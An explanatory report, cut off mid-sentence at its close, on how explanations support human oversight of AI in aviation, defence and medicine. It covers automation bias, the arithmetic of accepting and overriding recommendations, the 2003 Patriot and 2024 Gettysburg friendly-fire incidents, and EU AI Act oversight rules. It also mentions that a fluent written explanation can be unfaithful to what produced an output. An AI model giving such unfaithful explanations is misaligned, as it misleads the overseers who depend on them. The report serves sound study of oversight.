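# Explainability as a requirement for human oversight of AI in safety-critical operations

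## What an overseer needs to understand, and how to tell whether an explanation helps

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Explainability is the system's ability to give its intended users information they can use about why or how it reached an output. Regulators and engineers in aviation, medicine, defence and industrial control link the two because they reason that a person who cannot tell why a machine recommends something cannot tell when to refuse it. Researchers who tested this claim have often found no effect.

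Suppose two airliners are converging at the same altitude, and a decision-support tool proposes a clearance (an instruction to a pilot to fly a certain height, heading or route) for the northbound aircraft to climb 2,000 feet. The air traffic controller has twenty seconds to respond. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a research seminar on human oversight, describes several ways such a tool fails. It may have received wrong information or predicted a trajectory wrongly. It may solve one conflict but create another, or lack information the controller has. The controller can accept, adjust or replace the clearance, check with the pilot or a supervisor, switch the function off and go back to manual procedures, or call technical support.

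A controller who has twenty seconds to decide whether to issue a clearance suggested by the tool must know which aircraft it is meant to separate, what climb rate and wind the calculation used, and whether a third aircraft is above. The controller must also know what information the tool lacks. If the pilot reported an engine problem over the radio a minute ago, and the tool takes no input from the radio, the aircraft may be unable to follow a clearance that is sound on the tool's data. Knowing how the tool's neural network encodes a trajectory would not help the controller decide in that time.

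*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve articles on automated systems and takes from one of them four questions that users should be able to ask: why the system did A instead of B, when it fails or succeeds, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. Only the first question concerns the clearance on the screen. The controller needs answers to the other three before the clearance appears, and will get them mostly from training and experience with the tool.

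In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had twenty minutes to check an AI's grading of student tests, two exercises with 41 answers each. Participants often checked every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors where they knew the AI was weak, and they asked for insight into its capabilities as well as its decisions. Control-room operators also have to decide where to look for errors, although their work is very different from grading.

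### What oversight is for, and who does it

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. If a controller reads every explanation on the screen but still lets the same number of bad clearances through, the explanations have not made oversight more effective.

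The framework gives oversight three aims, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. This requires situation awareness, which means understanding what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An air traffic controller whose conflict tool has just failed needs to know the current traffic situation and has little use for the reasons behind the tool's last recommendation. Error detection means spotting inadequate behaviour while the system is running and deciding whether to override it by rejecting or replacing its output. Synergy requires the person to override wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that person and AI together do better than either would alone.

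Researchers call this last pattern appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A user who accepts every output from an accurate system may score well, but is only complying and will also accept the outputs that are wrong.

Some overseers also work closer to live operations than others. Controllers and their supervisors work in what Gaube and colleagues call the real-time layer, where they can stop or change a single output before it does harm. In the systemic layer, safety engineers, developers and experienced controllers study performance over weeks or months, then retrain the model or redesign the task. Compliance officers check the whole arrangement against regulations and can demand evidence or suspend a system.

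Different people need different explanations. An engineer tracing a bad trajectory prediction needs a log of the aircraft performance figures, wind estimates and waypoint calculations behind it. An accident investigator needs tamper-proof records and a way to replay the incident. A patient or job applicant affected by a decision needs grounds for accepting or contesting it. They all have more than twenty seconds to study an explanation, but a controller at a radar screen may not, and the engineer's log would be useless there. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the term "operational explainability" for explanations given to end users.

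### One condition out of four

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives none.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.
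- Self-control: the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles through an uneventful shift, until their mind wanders, has lost it.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to mitigate the risk. A person who must file a report after every override, and doubts they could justify one, may let a wrong output stand.

Explainability serves the second of these conditions, epistemic access. In a table of sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, Sterz and colleagues link "system understandability", their heading for explainable algorithms, what-if analyses and log files, only to epistemic access. They link training to all four conditions. An explanation cannot relieve a controller's fatigue or give the controller authority to switch off a tool.

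The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are self-reports, so they do not establish that the participants knew less, but they give designers reason to doubt that better information will make up for an override button that overseers cannot use effectively.

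An explanation meant to give the overseer epistemic access can still fail at several points. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the relevant cue must be available and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. If the conflict tool displays its assumed climb rate, the cue is available, but the controller may miss it among the other numbers on the screen, or see it and not realise that a heavily loaded aircraft cannot climb so fast. Adding more explanation makes more cues available and sometimes helps the overseer interpret them, but each added item makes the relevant cue harder to notice.

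### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues use an older formulation, in which people treat the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the automation did not prompt them. For example, a controller misses a conflict shown on the radar because the tool raised no alert. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation, such as a clearance into the path of a third aircraft, despite contrary evidence.

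An explanation attached to a recommendation can help only with errors of commission, because when the tool makes no recommendation there is nothing to explain. To guard against errors of omission, the controller needs a display of what the tool is monitoring and whether it is working.

Automation bias has causes other than carelessness. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks, and a long run without bad consequences can then lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. The bias is therefore most likely with the systems that make errors least often. Order also matters, because a person who sees the system's recommendation before forming a view tends to notice the evidence that agrees with it. Some researchers therefore propose showing the output only after the person has made a judgement.

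Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI in one way while increasing it in another. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, reports an online experiment in which 200 people did a price classification task, and some were shown which features had driven each AI recommendation. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer cases of people abandoning a correct judgement for a wrong AI one. But this sense of transparency was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a shift of responsibility towards the AI, both of which were associated with more such cases. The experimenters randomised only the explanations and measured trust and responsibility afterwards, so the evidence for these two indirect effects is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the explanations themselves. Participants also had little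 at stake. Still, the result suggests how a clear, well-made explanation could do harm, by making the system look competent even when it is wrong.

### Kinds of explanation

Designers have a fairly settled stock of explanations to choose from:

- Factor weights: a number for each input, showing how far it pushed the output one way or the other. LIME and SHAP are two common methods for computing them.
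- Heat maps: colouring laid over an image to mark the regions that most affected the output, such as a patch of lung on an X-ray.
- Similar cases: past examples close to the present one, with the labels they received.
- Counterfactuals: a change to the input that would have changed the output, as in "with less headwind, no climb".
- Confidence: an estimate of how likely the output is to be right.
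- Displayed plans: what the system will do or expects next, such as the projected track of each aircraft after the clearance.
- Written reasons: sentences, from a template or a language model, that give grounds for the output.

A system's confidence and displayed plans explain little about why it produced an output. They still belong on the list of what an overseer needs to understand, because the overseer has to use them to judge the output. Many designers also work with the wider notion of transparency, which covers showing what a system is doing, why, what it plans to do and how sure it is. Whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output, is a separate matter, and a fluent written explanation may be unfaithful.

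### From a wish to a requirement

Almost any display can meet a general demand that a system be transparent. A functional requirement states what the system must enable someone to do, in terms that can be tested. For the conflict tool, with invented figures, it might require that a qualified controller can name the aircraft a clearance separates and the climb rate it assumes within ten seconds of the clearance appearing. Across a set of test cases, controllers must also reject at least 80 per cent of the clearances that rest on a faulty flight plan and no more than 2 per cent of the sound ones. Whether the tool passes depends on how controllers perform with it, not on whether it displays a heat map or a single line of text.

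Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) formalize the same idea in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They value an explanation by how much it improves performance on a specified decision task. The task consists of the available actions, the possible states of the world with their prior probabilities, and a score for each action in each state. In their example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary one scores 0, and no biopsy scores a constant between 0 and 1.

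They then separate three quantities. The theoretic value is how much better an ideal decision-maker would be expected to score with all the information in the case than with only the base rates. If this gap is small, no explanation can help much with that task. For a decision they built from hospital records and chest X-rays, the gap was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the base-rate score, so there was room for an explanation to help. The human-complementary value is the part of the gap that people do not close unaided. The behavioural value is the causal effect of giving the explanation to real decision-makers. Only the behavioural value measures whether an explanation helps overseers, but a designer can use the other two to decide whether the experiment is worth running.

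The same framework shows that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and output adds nothing for a perfectly rational agent who already has both, because it only repackages them. If explanations help people, they do so by making up for human limits, such as too little time, too much data, or a pattern too faint to see. The proof assumes that the agent can see the inputs, which is often untrue in a control room. A controller who cannot see which wind estimate the tool used learns something new when the explanation displays it. That explanation is more likely to be useful than one that rearranges information already on the radar.

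Guo and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations, present in about half the studies, did not significantly improve decision quality. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) likewise concludes that explanations rarely help a human and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. The meta-analysis's average result could combine explanations that helped with others that hurt, so it doesn't show that any particular design fails, but whoever proposes a design should have to show that it helps.

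### The arithmetic of accepting and overriding

For tasks with two options, a short formula shows what has to be proved. Let p be the probability that the AI's recommendation is right. Let a be the rate at which the person accepts right recommendations, and o the rate at which the person overrides wrong ones. The pair reaches the right answer either when the person accepts right advice or when the person overrides wrong advice, so

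joint accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·o

With only two options, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. With more than two, as with clearances, o must be multiplied by the chance that the replacement is correct.

Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time (p = 0.90), and the person accepts 98 per cent of its right recommendations (a = 0.98) and catches a share o of its errors. Joint accuracy is then 0.882 + 0.10·o. Because the person also rejects some right recommendations, oversight improves on the AI's own 0.90 only if they catch more than 18 per cent of its errors. In general, o must exceed p(1 − a)/(1 − p), which rises steeply as the AI improves. At p = 0.99, with a still at 0.98, even a person who catches every error brings joint accuracy to only 0.9802, below the AI's own 0.99. Out of 10,000 recommendations, that person catches all 100 wrong ones but rejects 198 of the 9,900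 right ones. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, describes research showing the same pattern, in which people paired with highly reliable systems often do worse than the system alone.

Accuracy counts every error equally, so it does not settle whether such a system should run without a person. A needless change of clearance wastes fuel and a few minutes, provided the replacement is safe, while a missed error may destroy two aircraft. In the example above, a person who catches every error is worth having once a missed error does about twice as much harm as a needless override. If the person catches only 40 per cent of errors, a missed error must do about five times as much harm. Many safety-critical tasks easily exceed that ratio, but designers should state the ratio for their task rather than assume it.

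Now add an explanation to the tool that is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose it makes recommendations more convincing across the board:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (a) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden (o) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Needless overrides per 1,000 cases | 18 | 9 |
| Errors let through per 1,000 cases | 60 | 80 |
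| Joint accuracy | 0.922 | 0.911 |

With the explanation, the overseer and the AI are less accurate together than before, and the errors that now get through are the ones the overseer was there to stop. The pair is still more accurate than the AI alone. Needless overrides halve, and agreement between the overseer and the AI rises from 94.2 to 97.1 per cent, so a manager who tracked either figure would wrongly conclude that the explanation had helped.

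Accuracy alone can also mislead. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues work through a case in which the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and people who cannot tell good advice from bad accept half of it, which gives them 50 per cent accuracy. One explanation lowers acceptance to 30 per cent of recommendations and another raises it to 90 per cent, but accuracy rises to 60 per cent with both. With the first explanation, people catch every wrong recommendation (o = 1 in the formula) but reject more than half of the right ones. With the second, they catch no wrong recommendations (o = 0), and every override is a mistake. For a supervisor worried about accidents, these results are opposites even though the accuracy is the same. Schoeffer and colleagues also prove that a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong will never, on average, be more accurate than the AI, whatever share of its advice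 they accept. If such a person accepts 98 per cent of the recommendations from the 90 per cent tool, accuracy falls to 0.884.

A test of an explanation therefore has to report a and o separately, and it needs enough wrong recommendations to measure o. At p = 0.99, about 10,000 ordinary cases are needed to get 100 errors. Experimenters plant errors to avoid needing so many cases, but participants who see a wrong recommendation every few minutes may stay more alert than they would on a quiet shift.

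Accepting an AI's advice does not show that a person relied on it, because they might have reached the same answer alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) deals with this by comparing each person's judgement before and after the advice. If the initial judgement was right and the advice wrong, keeping the initial judgement counts as correct self-reliance and switching as over-reliance. If the initial judgement was wrong and the advice right, switching counts as correct reliance on the AI and not switching as incorrect self-reliance. If the person and the AI agreed from the start, the method cannot show whether the person relied on the advice. The method suits a laboratory or a radiologist's reading room better than a radar position, where nobody records an initial judgement.

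*In Search of Verifiability* distinguishes two ways to judge whether a person relied on an AI appropriately. Judged by outcome, accepting the AI's answer was appropriate if it turned out to be right. Judged by strategy, deferring was appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person. The two standards can conflict when a controller overrules a tool that usually does better on such conflicts and happens to be right, because the override was appropriate by outcome but not by strategy. Anyone who uses past overrides to train controllers has to decide which standard to reward.

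## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the Iraq war, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers, and its main job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. In both cases the software reported an incoming missile, and the people with the authority to refuse the engagement did not do so.

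Patriot used no machine learning. Programmers had written rules that classified each track (the radar's record of a moving object) by its flight profile and other features, including whether the object answered an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had more than 35 years' experience with such systems, much of it with the US Army, when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where Hawley considers the same logic "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations.

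### The Tornado

Just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending through about 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, flying straight at the battery. An identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge brought no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. It fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator. The official account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an RAF board of inquiry.

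The crew had almost nothing to check the symbol against. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the computer's criteria for classifying the track as a missile, so the IFF challenge that seemed to confirm the classification added little new evidence. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery could send encrypted challenges, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a wider view of the airspace the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

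### The F/A-18

Commanders now wanted a second check before any battery fired. According to Hawley, they had crews leave the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Pilots were also wary of Patriot. Two days after the Tornado loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery (Ding, 2024). Nobody was hurt. In his last e-mail home before he died, Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from the carrier Kitty Hawk, named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns (UPI, 2003).

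On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding adds that when neighbouring Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". Two batteries reported an incoming missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, which drew on US Central Command's summary of its investigation. If the radars were interfering with each other, the second report came from the same fault and did not independently confirm the first.

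The battalion tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that he meant only to prepare them and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its interceptor switched on its seeker near the missile's predicted position, found White's aircraft instead, and killed him.

Someone could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley calls this criticism hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an aircraft.

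### What an explanation could have changed

The Patriot system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its classification criteria were too loose. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Ministry of Defence board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. If the display had explained the symbol by listing the criteria the track met, it would have shown a matching flight profile and no IFF reply. Both entries would have been true, and a crew that read them would have had more reason to fire.

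A list of the information the computer lacked would have been more useful. A message such as "Mode 1 not checked, no codes loaded" takes a few seconds to read and gives the crew less reason to assume that an aircraft that doesn't reply is an enemy, though a power failure might have prevented a Mode 1 reply as well. A warning that the classification was marginal could have helped more, because the board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had delayed firing. The crew would still have had to weigh the delay against the chance that a real missile was about to hit them.

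Information about the traffic as a whole was also missing. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition sorties in thirty days, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Software that mistook just one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would therefore show crews about nine false missiles along with the nine real ones. It would identify about 99.98 per cent of friendly flights correctly, but only about half of the missiles it displayed would be real. The true rate of false tracks may have been quite different, but they were common enough to be noticed. Robert Riggs, a reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, described operators looking at incoming missiles on their screens and wondering whether they were real, in an account that the AI Incident Database reproduces. An explanation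 of a single track does not convey how often such tracks are false, which crews need to know before their shift starts.

Explaining the classification would not have helped in the F/A-18 case, because interference had given the software data that looked like a missile. The director misunderstood what his own order would do. A line on his display reading "Batteries in automatic: will fire when ready" would have addressed that mistake, and he could have read it in two seconds. Of the information missing in the two shootdowns, this is what a screen could most plausibly have supplied in time.

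Changing the display would do less to fix problems with training. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the British board found that their training had covered generic threats and neglected false alarms. The crews had some reason to trust Patriot. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Several analysts describe the shootdowns as automation bias, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had hardly any contrary evidence to ignore. Its members may well have trusted the computer too much, but a more sceptical crew would have seen the same symbol and the same lack of a reply from the aircraft.

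The training reflected choices the Army had made over two decades. Hawley recalls that when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode at all. But ballistic missiles are too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement, and after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on automatic mode while reducing its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of the consequences in a 1992 paper, and twelve years later a member of the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Testers had also found before the war that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but Ding reports that nobody corrected the fault or added it to operator training.

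Ding mainly blames the development process, in which the contractor, Raytheon, heard from operators only when the design was nearly finished. He doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would have had too little time and information to override the classification. He seems right about the information but is less convincing about the time, at least for the Tornado. Holding fire a little longer would probably have saved the aircraft, and a crew that had practised on false alarms might have waited.

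Patriot classified targets using written rules, so the inquiry could establish that the Tornado's flight profile had met the criteria, and engineers could rewrite them. A trained neural network has no such list of rules to read or edit, which makes it harder to explain and repair. A crew with only a label, a minute to decide and no independent source of evidence would be badly placed with either kind of system. The rarity of real threats would also have the same effect on the share of alarms that are false.

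### Patriot and AEGIS

Like Patriot, the US Navy's AEGIS system, which defends warships, can identify tracks, rank threats and fire without human input unless someone intervenes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the two systems to argue that an organisation can build automation bias into its procedures. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and training emphasised drills. In the Navy, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when AEGIS is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and advises getting as many air units as possible on to a contact that does not reply.

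The contrast is useful, but it cannot isolate the effect of doctrine because the crews' circumstances also differed. A cruiser has a large team in one room and, normally, data links to other ships and aircraft, while the Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot crews in Iraq were also there mainly to stop ballistic missiles, which leave less time for deliberation than most aircraft do. Even under the 1991 manual, sailors are to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and it does not give the right reply, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did in the one minute it had.

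Kahn and colleagues do not claim that the Navy's approach is safe, and they cite a counterexample. In July 1988 the AEGIS cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The system had correct data showing the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. Ding traces the error partly to the display, which showed altitude but not its rate of change, so operators had to compare readings and work out the trend themselves during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built AEGIS, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. By some accounts the system had also reassigned the airliner's track number to a US aircraft landing on a carrier, in which case some of the crew may have been reading accurate figures for the wrong aircraft. An upward arrow, or an alert that the track number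 had changed, would have helped the crew more than any explanation of the system's reasoning.

On 22 December 2024, a month after CSET published the study, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles during Houthi attacks in the Red Sea and fired on both. One jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the other missile passed a plane's length or two behind its target. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the IFF system had failed repeatedly during the deployment and that the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The Washington Times (2025) reported that these sailors had come on duty at a shift change while the jets were flying back and saw the jets as unknown contacts, although investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified them as friendly.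 The tactical data link had also been dropping out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators on the crew's "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

A silent IFF fault, unknown to the people deciding whether to fire, contributed to the loss of the Tornado in 2003 and of the F/A-18 in 2024, although the two services followed opposite doctrines. The Gettysburg's crew did have contrary evidence, which makes its failure less excusable. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the failure to too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues who speak up. A handful of accidents over nearly four decades cannot show which service's approach is safer, but they suggest that telling people to rely on their own judgement helps little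 when nobody tells them which of their instruments has failed.

### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without permission, even in self-defence. No battery fired again during the war, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. He regards them as impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often no time to ask for permission.

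The RAF's reviewing commander recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that both changes were under way. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, which was already known from exercises to perform poorly, and for safe return corridors for aircraft. It also called for new software, displays and training to give operators more control over the battery.

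The Army added another layer of oversight to engagement decisions and began training crews on incidents like those of 2003. Instructors now teach operators to query the system about a track to confirm or reject its classification, an approach that relies on the operator to seek an explanation. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is sometimes wrong. But the Army had not lengthened training substantially, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still had similar incidents, particularly when events departed from the script.

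## What European and US law require an overseer to be able to understand

The Patriot crews of 2003 did not know how often their system mistook friendly aircraft for missiles, and the director in the F/A-18 case did not know, or had forgotten, that his batteries were in automatic mode. The European Union's AI Act will require suppliers of many civilian AI systems to give overseers this kind of information. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes. The United States has no comparable general law, but it does exempt medical software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a doctor can check the basis of the software's recommendations.

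The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force in August 2024, but its oversight rules do not apply yet. Most of them bind the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, while others bind the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or a power company.

### The five clauses of Article 14

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes many safety-critical uses. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. Overseers must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do what clauses (a) to (e) describe.

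Clause (a) requires that overseers be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. One limitation of the air traffic tool that proposes clearances is that it receives no radio input, and a controller has to learn this before the shift.

Under clause (b), overseers must be able "to remain aware" that people may rely on the system's output automatically or too heavily, which the Act calls automation bias. This applies particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for decisions made by people.

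Clause (c) comes closest to requiring explanations. It requires that overseers be able "to correctly interpret" the output. It gives "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account, but does not oblige the provider to supply any particular one. Either a heat map or a line of text stating what a score of 70 means might satisfy the clause.

Clause (d) covers the decision not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Clause (e) requires a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The safe state matters in industrial control. For example, switching off an AI that controls the cooling of a chemical reactor is safe only if something else takes over the cooling.

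Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. Clauses (a) and (c) of Article 14 serve one of these, epistemic access, and clauses (d) and (e) serve another, causal power. Article 14 has no clause on fatigue or boredom, or on whether the overseer has any reason to want to intervene. It prescribes a checking procedure only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

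### Instructions, logs and the deployer's duties

The provider's instructions should give an overseer much of what they need to know before a shift. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists the minimum contents, which include the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people and specifications for its input data. They must describe the oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting its output.

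Article 13 also requires the system itself to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". One item in the list covers explanation in the narrower sense. It requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's capability "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output", but does not require every system to have that capability. Interpreting an output differs from explainability, which the German engineering association VDE, following an international technical report on software testing, defines as the level of understanding of how a system reached a result. An overseer could interpret an output correctly without that understanding, or misread it despite having it.

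The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. But the article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each result. It does not expressly require a power-grid or hospital tool to record whether the overseer accepted a recommendation, and without that record nobody can calculate how often overseers catch errors.

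The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the system's instructions, monitor it, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The article does not define "support", which could include enough staff and time. It also lets deployers organise their own resources, so a hospital could presumably still make doctors justify every override in writing. Sterz and colleagues warn that this may lead doctors to let wrong outputs stand.

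### Which systems, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III, such as being a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The second is to be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a product's safety component.

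The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It kept the wording of Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 but changed which systems they apply to.

| Use | How the Act covers it | Date |
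|---|---|---|
| Safety components in electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure | Directly, through Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | Directly, through Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through new rules under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Civil aviation | Through aviation law, for which the EU Aviation Safety Agency is preparing rules | Set by aviation rules |

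The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that shuts a waterworks' valve when pressure rises too high would count. Software that schedules the pumps to save electricity would normally be excluded, unless a bad schedule could burst a main and endanger people.

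Two changes could weaken the oversight rules for particular products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include Article 14, because product law such as the medical device regulations already gives equivalent protection. These limits must not lower the overall level of protection. For machinery, the Commission must add the Act's design requirements to the Machinery Regulation, but Article 26 is not on the list of provisions to be added. An engineer designing an AI safety component for a factory press will therefore have to meet a version of Article 14, but the factory's duty to assign competent overseers will have to come from other law.

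Systems already on the market get a further exemption. A provider that sells the first unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A control room not run by a public authority could still be using an exempt system in the 2030s.

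### The unfinished standards

Much of the delay was caused by harmonised standards, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to follow them, but if a provider follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

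A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC has been responsible for the AI standards since 2021. In October 2025 the two bodies agreed on exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The Commission announced the first Official Journal reference on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That standard covers providers' quality management, or how a company runs its processes, and does little to settle what an overseer must understand.

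Logging, transparency and human oversight originally shared one draft standard, which the committee has since split into three parts. The Spanish AI supervisory agency (AESIA) still refers to the single draft in its *Human oversight guideline*, a non-binding guide for use until the standards arrive. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the part on logging, went to national members for comment in May 2026. The part on transparency is listed in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The part on human oversight appeared in Germany on 7 August 2026 as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment until 7 October.

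### The US test of independent review

In 2016 the US Congress removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the exclusion. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

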